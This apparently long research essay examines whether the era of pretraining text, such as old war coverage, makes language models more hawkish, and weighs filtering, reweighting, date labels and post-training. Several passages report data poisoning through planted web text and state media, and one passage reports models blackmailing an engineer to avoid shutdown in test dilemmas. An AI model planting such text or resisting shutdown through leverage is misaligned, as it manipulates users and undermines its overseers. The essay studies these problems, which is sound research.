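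Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism, but the models seem to adopt a persona that fits the data. If so, old text might teach a model attitudes to war even when the text is about something else. For example, a model that learned to write like the author of a 1910 household manual could also pick up that author's views on empire. This is speculation, and there is some evidence that it wouldn't always happen. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained models to support particular sports teams and asked them nine political questions chosen in advance. The models did not shift in the liberal and conservative directions Terry had predicted, although they sometimes gave radical or incoherent answers.

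### Scripted news and planted text

The experiment on Chinese state media is the best model for a test of period, because it controlled for the date. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three collections: news that the Chinese government had scripted, unscripted news from state-controlled media that matched the scripted news by topic and date, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every copy then had the same kind of ordinary post-training in English.

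After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The matched news covered similar events on similar dates, so the additional effect of the scripted articles probably came from how they described those events. A test of the effect of period would instead match the source and vary the date.

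The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable than another, not how much more favourable it was. Llama 2 was also trained on relatively little Chinese text, which may have made its answers in Chinese unusually easy to change. But the team's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that the effect spread to other languages and was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

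Propaganda can also enter the original pretraining data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora. Neither audit shows how such text affects a model pretrained on it.

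In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text that outsiders plant on ordinary websites can survive crawling and filtering often enough to matter. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training data small amounts of text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped.

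When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of pairs, compared with 52.5% without the planted text. Much smaller amounts also had a clear effect. But after ordinary post-training the difference was only 2.6 percentage points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

By contrast, the effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment lasted through post-training, perhaps because their text was about AI systems. If that is the reason, researchers are more likely to find an effect of period in base models than in finished assistants, because writing about war is more like the text about aircraft makers.

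The planted text was also much more uniform than old writing about war. It consisted of short passages that all made the same point and recurred throughout training. If a thousandth of a corpus came from 1960s newspapers, that text would include arguments for and against military force, along with many articles on unrelated subjects such as football.

### Why small, late doses may mislead

All of the text in the last stage of the smaller Qwen model's training came to about 165 million tokens, which would be less than 0.003% of the text that Olmo 3 trained on. Text used on its own at the end of training can have far more influence than the same text spread through pretraining, so the 14.4-point shift should not be read as an estimate of what a few per cent of old text does.

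A toy example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model's rate of recommending force is a single number $q$, and every text it reads moves $q$ 1% of the way towards the rate in that text, $r_t$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + 0.01\,(r_t - q_t)$$

As in the earlier examples, old texts recommend force 80% of the time and recent ones 40%. The model starts at 40% and trains on 1,000 texts, 50 of them (5%) old. If the old texts come last, $q$ ends at $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 56%, an increase of 16 points. If they are spread evenly through the training text, $q$ ends near 42%, an increase of only 2 points.

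In practice, developers usually make the steps smaller towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the influence of late text. But a new round of training on a small corpus often begins with larger steps again.

The uniformity of the training text also matters. If 200 answers in a row favour free markets, the simplest explanation is that their author is right-wing, and the model can extend that author's views to other subjects. If the same answers were spread among millions of pages by other people, they would only show what some economists think. The weaker results with mixed data fit this explanation. The models in the Grokipedia and economics-question experiments do not appear to have gone through normal post-training before they were tested, so those experiments would not reveal any fading of the kind that Graf and colleagues found.

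The late experiments could also understate the effect. Old text in pretraining is present while the model forms its basic associations, and the small shifts that Feng and colleagues found suggest that these associations are hard to change later. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters may also limit how much a model can change. On balance, I expect the late experiments to overstate the effect, mainly because the added text is so concentrated, but they can't show by how much.

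### The missing experiment

No study yet appears to vary only the period of the training text and then measure a model's views on conflict. The models trained on single crawl years differ in the date of their training text, but their developers tested prediction rather than opinion. Talkie and its web-trained twin differ in the type of text as well as the period.

Newspapers that have published continuously would be a good source. The archive that Iacoviello and Tong searched has about 1.3 million articles per decade. At 800 tokens per article (a guess), one decade is roughly a billion tokens, which is too little to train a good model from scratch. Graf and colleagues used 40 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 1.3 billion parameters would get 52 billion tokens, and one decade of articles would make up about 2% of them.

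One group of models would therefore train on 98% shared text and 2% newspaper articles from the 1960s, and the other on the same shared text and 2% newspaper articles from the 2010s. The shared text should contain as little from these newspapers as possible. Both groups would get the same number of tokens, in the same order, with the newspaper articles spread throughout. This would test the effect of a few per cent of old text under conditions roughly like those of real training.

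The two sets of articles should match in newspaper, section, length, topic and amount of war coverage. A second pair of sets could leave the amount of war coverage unmatched, to show whether it has an effect separate from how the articles describe war. The 1960s articles come from scans, so the newer articles would need similar scanning errors. The researchers should also score both sets for hawkishness before training. If the two decades were equally hawkish, they could choose shorter periods with a larger contrast, such as 1964 and 1968.

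Even then, publication year would not be quite the only difference, because the events covered also change from year to year. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing articles about the same event from different years, such as 1962 reports on the Cuban missile crisis and anniversary articles from 2012. But those differ in genre, and researchers probably can't completely separate the effect of the later writers' hindsight from the effect of the period they wrote in.

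After pretraining, researchers should give every model the same post-training and test it both before and after that step. Crisis scenarios like those in the existing benchmarks would suit the finished models, but base models need a simpler test.

### A score for base models

Graf and colleagues' method of comparing two continuations adapts well to war. Let $x_i$ be the description of a crisis, $h_i$ a hawkish continuation and $d_i$ a dovish one. The score over $n$ items is

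$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(h_i \mid x_i) - \log P(d_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the hawkish continuations on average. No human or model has to judge the answers, and the model being tested doesn't need to follow instructions.

Suppose an item reads "Gunboats have surrounded the island. The government should", followed by either "send the navy" or "send an envoy". The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on those before it. With invented numbers for one model from each group, and treating every word as one token:

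| Model | "send the navy" | "send an envoy" | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0030 | 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.0018 | ln(0.0030 / 0.0018) = 0.51 |
| 2010s | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.0018 | 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0024 | ln(0.0018 / 0.0024) = −0.29 |

The difference is 0.80, so the odds of the navy over the envoy are about 2.2 times as high in the 1960s model. The two phrases should have the same number of tokens, because each additional token lowers a phrase's probability.

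A single item like this could easily mislead. The result may only reflect that newspapers in the 2010s used the word "envoy" more often. Subtracting the score for a neutral prompt, as suggested for talkie, would help. Another solution is to use the same words in both continuations, such as "attack rather than negotiate" and "negotiate rather than attack". Changes in how common the words are should then largely cancel out, although word order could still matter.

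The test also needs a control topic unrelated to politics. Paired continuations about jigsaw puzzles would work if attitudes to the puzzles have not changed since the 1960s. If the control score differs between the groups as much as the war score does, the cause is probably a general difference in style.

Finally, there have to be enough runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between the groups 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

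$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per group. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the articles from the two decades recommend force at rates 40 points apart. If the newspaper articles supply 25% of what the models draw on for a question about war, the rate of force changes by 10 points. Around a rate of 50%, this is a difference of about 0.4 in the score, and a handful of runs per group would be plenty. If the articles supply only 2%, the difference is about 0.03, and the experiment would need well over 100 runs per group.

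Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four nodes of H100 chips. With eight chips per node and a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, each run would cost about $860. Ten runs in each of two groups would cost about $17,000. That many runs is enough to detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

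## What selecting and reweighting data could change

Developers already decide which pages to keep, how often to sample them and what to teach a model after pretraining. A developer who worries that a model is too hawkish could adjust any of these decisions without waiting for such an experiment. Researchers have tested how most of the available methods affect factual knowledge, test scores, offensive language or misbehaviour by AI agents, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of them changes what a model says about war.

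### Filtering out hawkish text

The simplest method is to delete text. A classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those above some threshold. No one appears to have published a test of this on hawkish text, but there is a good one on offensive text.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora. For some versions, they removed documents that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. The strictest filter kept 61% of C4. Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, perhaps partly because the models had less text to learn from. The models best at recognising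 toxic text were trained on data from which the team had removed the least toxic documents.

A model trained on little hawkish text might recommend force less often, but it might also be worse at telling a bluff from an ultimatum or predicting what a hawkish government will do next. Anyone analysing a war needs a model that can do both. The toxicity results suggest that deleting hawkish text would weaken these abilities, which is a serious objection to deletion.

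Filters also delete text that they shouldn't, particularly when the target is rare. Suppose 0.5% of a corpus is hawkish writing about war, and a classifier catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 2% of everything else. The filter would remove 0.45% of the corpus correctly and 1.99% by mistake, so more than four fifths of the deleted text would not be hawkish. Running the classifier only on text about war would reduce these errors. But it might still flag a history that quotes the case for retaliation after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, even if the historian's point is that the second attack never happened.

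Longpre and colleagues found that books were among the highest-quality sources in the Pile and also the most toxic. Good writing about war is probably also high in toxicity, because histories and memoirs describe violence at length.

A developer could remove some hawkish text instead of all of it. If 40 of 100 documents about war are hawkish, 10 are dovish and 50 are neutral, the stance score is 0.30. Deleting all the hawkish documents changes the score to −0.17, which is dovish. Deleting half of them changes it to 0.125 and leaves 20 examples of hawkish arguments in the training data.

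### Giving periods different weights

Reweighting applies the same idea to whole periods. If a period supplies a share $p$ of the corpus and the developer wants it to supply a share $q$, each of its documents gets the weight

$$w = \frac{q}{p}$$

A document with a weight of 2 appears twice as often in training as it otherwise would. The cost is that uneven weights make the model depend more on some documents and less on others. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample fraction:

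$$\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2 / p_i}$$

This equals 1 when every weight is 1. A value of 0.61 means that averages from the reweighted corpus are about as reliable as averages from an ordinary sample 61% as large. This value is only a rough guide to how much a language model would lose from the reweighting.

In the invented corpus used earlier to calculate the average stance $S$, text about war was most hawkish in 2001–2008 (0.30), neutral in 2009–2016 and slightly hawkish in 2017–2025 (0.10). These are the results of four possible mixes:

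| Mix | 2001–2008 | 2009–2016 | 2017–2025 | $S$ | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 10% | 35% | 55% | 0.104 | 100% |
| First period halved | 5% | 36.9% | 58.1% | 0.087 | 97% |
| First period removed | 0% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.070 | 90% |
| Equal periods | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.167 | 61% |

Halving the amount of data from the most hawkish period has little downside but also little effect. It lowers $S$ from 0.104 to 0.087. If every writer favoured either force (1) or talks (−1), the share favouring force would fall by 0.8 percentage points. The training experiment outlined earlier would need well over 100 runs per group to detect a difference of that size.

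The seemingly neutral choice of giving all periods equal weight makes this corpus about 60% more hawkish, because it more than triples the weight of the years after September 2001. The result also depends on where the periods begin and end. If the developer treated 2009–2025 as a single period and still weighted all periods equally, $S$ would be 0.209 instead of 0.167 for the same documents.

No choice of weights can make the invented corpus dovish, because $S$ is an average of the periods' own scores and none of those scores is dovish. Even making it neutral would require discarding all data except that from 2009–2016.

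Reweighting whole periods also changes a lot of text that isn't about war. In the example, only 4% of the text from 2001–2008 is about war, so for every token about war, the developer also removes 24 about other subjects. Halving only that period's text about war would lower $S$ to 0.088, almost the same result, and would affect just 0.2% of the corpus. A developer who can already identify text about war has little reason to reweight anything else. Switching to a different ready-made corpus is even less promising, because differently curated corpora lean the same way on most political issues.

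Some developers have already given extra weight to text from a particular date, apparently without intending to. According to *Dated Data*, the Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its creators sampled it three times as often as its size would suggest. Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, predicts that version of Wikipedia best. So weighting can determine how old a model's encyclopedia text seems, but that is a much smaller effect than determining its opinions.

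The best evidence that the age of pretraining data still matters after later training comes from Longpre and colleagues. They rebuilt C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and trained a model on each version. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years. A one-year gap between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.84 points for a one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test. Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not eliminate the effect of the pretraining data's age, though the effect almost disappeared in models with only 20 million parameters.

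This makes it more plausible that the period of the training text could affect a finished assistant. But a model can do badly on these tasks just because it doesn't know recent names and slang. Outdated vocabulary could remain after fine-tuning even if outdated attitudes to war did not.

### Putting dates on documents

A developer can also keep the mix as it is and label each document with its date, for example by starting it with "In 1962". The model can then learn that writers in 1962 and 2020 say different things, without having to infer the period from the style. In the invented corpus, a prompt dated 2001–2008 would draw on text with an average score of 0.30, and a prompt dated 2009–2016 on text with an average of zero. This method removes no text, so the model still learns about hawks.

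Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, give a formula for how much such a label can help. Let $F$ be a fact that changes over time, such as someone's employer, $V$ its value and $Y$ the year. The lowest possible loss falls by

$$L_{\text{without year}} - L_{\text{with year}} = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid F)$$

where the right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is how much the year reveals about the value once the model knows which fact is in question.

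The formula also applies to opinions. In the example from the beginning, older writers supply a quarter of the relevant text and recommend force twice as often as recent ones. The lowest possible average loss on the word "force" or "talks" is 0.69 without dates and 0.63 with them, so training favors using the dates. If both groups recommended force equally often, the dates would not lower this loss, and training would not favor using them.

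Labelling training text by date has helped models learn facts. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that a model trained with date labels could learn new facts roughly as well as a model retrained from scratch, in one-thirtieth of the training steps and without getting worse on older facts. *TiC-LM*, the benchmark built from 114 Common Crawl releases, also suggests trying timestamps at a larger scale. Developers could also label who wrote each text, such as a newspaper, a defence ministry or a forum user. No one seems to have tested whether either kind of label changes how readily a model recommends force.

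It is unclear how a model trained with date labels would respond when a user doesn't give a date. The developer could add today's date to every conversation, but in the invented corpus that would barely change the score, since text from 2017–2025 scores 0.10 and the whole mix scores 0.104. Labels are more useful for studying the effect of period than for making a model less hawkish. A researcher could ask one model the same question about a blockade with the labels 1964 and 1968 instead of training two models. However, the model might treat the label as an instruction to imitate the 1960s and produce a caricature.

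### Training in order of time

Developers normally shuffle their text before training. If they trained on it in chronological order instead, the most recent writing would come last and probably have more influence. In the toy model from the discussion of late training, 50 old texts among 1,000 raised the rate of recommending force by 16 points when they came last. When they came first, the rate ended at its starting point of 40%, because the 950 recent texts that followed erased their effect.

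Zhao and Zhu observed this kind of forgetting in small models. They invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained models on the same records about them in either chronological or random order. Depending on the model, the records included dates always, half the time or never. Models trained in chronological order did best on the period they had just seen and poorly on the others, while models trained in random order did well on every period. But the chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to replace an old fact with a new one.

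Zhao and Zhu's experiment also shows that date labels and chronological order don't combine well. People rarely change jobs from one record to the next, so a model trained on the records in order can predict someone's employer without using the year. It has to use the dates only if the records are shuffled. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the earlier records and kept those from 2021–2024 in order, the model answered questions about both the past and the present well, and it still took 16% to 44% fewer steps to update than one trained on fully shuffled records.

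Chronological training also works at a more realistic scale. For *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each. One was trained on Common Crawl releases from 2018 to 2025 in order, about 315 billion tokens per year, and the other on shuffled releases from 2020 to 2024. The ordered model scored lower on general tests for the first half of training but had caught up by the end. It did better on recent facts, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year, while the shuffled model did better on older ones.

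The two models were not trained on the same releases, so order was not the only difference. Pages from 2025 contain many facts about 2024, which should help the fully trained ordered model on questions about that year. Fabre and colleagues also tested the ordered model when its training data had reached only the end of 2024, and that version doesn't have this problem.

Newer opinions may not replace older ones in a model the way newer facts do. When someone changes jobs, a model that still names the old employer is wrong. A 2020 essay in favour of arms control doesn't make a 1962 essay against it wrong in the same way. If recent text did replace older attitudes, a model's views on war would depend heavily on when its training data ended. A model that finished training on text from the first weeks of a war might be much more hawkish than one that finished on text from a year earlier or, judging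 by the coverage of Vietnam, four years later.

Researchers could check this with little compute, because Fabre and colleagues saved a version of the ordered model after each year and planned to release them. They could test the 2021 and 2022 versions on the same paired continuations about war to see whether the invasion of Ukraine changed the models' answers. The 2022 version was also trained on more text, so the test would need the shuffled model at the same two stages as a control.

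#### Replaying old text

A developer who keeps updating a model can limit forgetting by mixing in text from earlier periods, which researchers call replay. *TiC-LM* tested this on models with 3 billion parameters that received one month of crawled text at a time. At month $t$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens came from the new month, and each earlier month supplied

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{t-1}$$

of them. With $\alpha$ at one half, the last of the 114 months supplied 50% of the tokens in its own round, and every earlier month supplied 0.44%.

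*TiC-LM* found that models updated without replay forgot much of the older crawls. When half of the training tokens were replayed from older months and the size of the training steps followed a suitable schedule, the updated model predicted web text about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Replay improved predictions about mathematics but worsened them about PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly and did not exist when the earliest pages were crawled.

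War probably belongs in both groups, because the names of ministers and the position of a front line change from month to month, while the basic arguments about deterrence have changed much less since Schelling. A replay rate that preserves a model's knowledge of Cold War strategy might therefore make it worse at following a current war.

The replay rate and the starting point also determine how much of the training text comes from each period. The *TiC-LM* models were first trained on 110 billion tokens of text from May 2013 alone, out of 440 billion in total, so that month supplied at least a quarter of their training data. Even giving every month an equal share of the text would not give each an equal share of news about war, because the proportion of pages from news sites fell sharply in the 2017 crawls.

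### When the dates are wrong

Reweighting by period, date labels and chronological training all depend on dates that most web pages don't have. About 35% of the addresses in the C4 audit had no copy in the Internet Archive to date them by. If 10% of the dated pages in such a corpus come from 2001–2008, the period's true share could be anywhere from 6.5%, if none of the undated pages come from it, to 41.5%, if all of them do. A developer who tries to halve the amount of text from the period can only cut pages that have dates. If the undated pages have the same mix of periods as the dated ones, this removes about a third of the period's text instead of half.

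Wrong dates are worse than missing ones, because a developer who wants more recent writing would give extra weight to a 1962 speech that a website's software had dated 2020.

One cautious way to date a text is to use the latest date on which someone could have produced it. *SciTBERT* (2026) does this for scientific papers, patents and web pages, and trains a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The training data for its 2015 model should therefore include nothing written in 2016, though it may miss some text written in 2015. This method is sensible when the aim is to keep later facts out, but it doesn't help with reweighting, where dating a text too late is as harmful as dating it too early.

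Researchers could avoid much of this problem by reweighting only sources with reliable dates, such as newspaper archives and parliamentary records, by period. These sources make up a small share of a web corpus but probably a larger share of its text about war.

### Adding writing about restraint

Panda and Reddie would rather add text than remove it, and have asked strategists to write more about restraint and ending wars. In a rough calculation, making the invented corpus neutral would require adding dovish text (with a score of −1) equal to 0.285% of the corpus. For a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, this is about 17 billion tokens, or more than 120,000 books of 100,000 words each, which is more than any group of strategists could write.

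A narrower subject needs far less added text. If the corpus contained only 20 million tokens about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, 150 books would double the amount. This is much closer to what Panda and Reddie have in mind. Such books would add knowledge, whereas filtering removes it, and they wouldn't need to argue for peace. A detailed account of how two governments could arrange a ceasefire gives a model an option that might otherwise be missing from its answers.

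Some of this writing may already exist, because declassified records contain some of the private doubts that Panda and Reddie find missing from public doctrine. Many of these records are probably in the long scanned PDFs that Common Crawl cuts short. Downloading and transcribing the complete files might add more examples of restraint to a corpus than commissioning new essays would, although the records also show that some officials wanted to attack.

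Language models could write the training text instead. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* to change how Anthropic's model Claude behaves in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained a base model on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, and then on ordinary conversations. Stories totalling 14 million tokens, or about 100 books, significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though they weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the test. In another experiment, a larger collection of stories and of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

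Like Tice and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues used text about the kind of character that the model later plays. Essays by human strategists on how to end wars aren't about that kind of character. If this choice of text is why both experiments worked, stories in which an AI adviser helps a government out of a crisis might have more effect than a larger number of essays. But a company that wrote thousands of such stories would be deliberately choosing what its model says about foreign policy, and people reading the model's advice would have no way of knowing.

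### Changing the model after pretraining

Post-training needs much less text than any change to the corpus, and developers can repeat it whenever they find a problem. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that post-training already has more influence than pretraining on which countries a model favours. Users can also change the prompt. Doing so more than halved one small model's escalation in a wargame, but it works only when someone remembers to do it.

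Getting the change to carry over to new situations is difficult. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations, or 30 million tokens, that closely resembled their test and in which the assistant resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its reasons and values in the training conversations, the rate fell to about 3%. They also tried very different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. On the test, 3 million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the conversations that resembled it. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

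For war, this suggests that training a model to pick negotiation in crisis games would be a poor solution, because its scores in those games would improve but its advice elsewhere might not. The games would also stop being a useful test. Training it on conversations in which it helps an official think through a crisis, and explains when force is and isn't justified, would be closer to what worked for Claude, though someone would have to decide what counts as a good explanation.

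Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose narrowest training also generalised worst. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that answers calmly in a chat will stay calm in a military simulation.

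One possible explanation, from Kutasov and colleagues, is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation is unlike anything in its safety training. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. A wargame that tells a model it is the leader of State Alpha moves it even further from its usual role as an assistant. If this explanation is right, the mix of periods in the training data could have little effect on answers to everyday questions about foreign policy and a much larger effect on behavior in wargames.

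Some evidence about how far post-training can reach is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed post-training methods for ten known problems, including deception and excessive flattery, though none of the ten was about war. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

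All ten problems had public benchmarks on which less of the bad behaviour was clearly better, but the right amount of hawkishness isn't zero. An agent told to minimise a hawkishness score could produce a model that recommends talks even as a foreign army advances on the capital.

### What mix would be fair

Someone therefore has to choose a target, for the corpus or for the model's answers, and every obvious candidate has problems.

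Developers who leave the corpus alone avoid making a deliberate choice about war, but there is no particular reason to think the present mix is fair, because it is a side effect of how the crawler chooses pages and how developers filter them. If they weighted each period equally, the result would depend on where they drew the boundaries between periods, as the invented example showed. If they matched the corpus to everything people have ever published, the periods and countries that published the most would get the most weight.

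A developer could also reweight the data so that its average stance is neutral. But this counts a call to start a war and a call to resist an invasion as equally hawkish. If most writers support a country that is defending itself, the developer would have to give extra weight to the minority who don't to reach a neutral average. The reweighting would also build in the biases of the classifier that measures stance.

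A developer could instead set a target for the finished model's answers. A panel of people from several countries could answer a set of crisis questions, and the developer could then adjust the data or the post-training until the model recommended force about as often as the panel did. This would at least provide the human comparison that existing benchmarks lack. But a panel of generals would produce a different model than a panel of aid workers would, so people would then argue about who should sit on the panel.

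Opponents of any deliberate adjustment can also cite the Chinese state media results. If scripted news can make a model more favourable to a government, so can a government's reweighting of a corpus, and outsiders would find the reweighting harder to notice because every document would be genuine. I think this is a better argument for openness about the data mix than for leaving it alone, since a government or company could reweight its data this way whether or not anyone had agreed on a fair mix.

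Developers can disclose the mix of their training data without deciding what it should be. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommended that researchers at least report the time period of all the data they use. For war, a useful report would give each period's share of the corpus, how much of its text is about war, the average stance of that text, and how much of the corpus has no reliable date. Anyone could then put their own target into the formulas above and see how far the corpus is from it. Researchers could also check whether models with more hawkish corpora give more hawkish answers. Even companies that keep their corpora secret could publish a few pages of these figures, which would reveal much less than the data itself.
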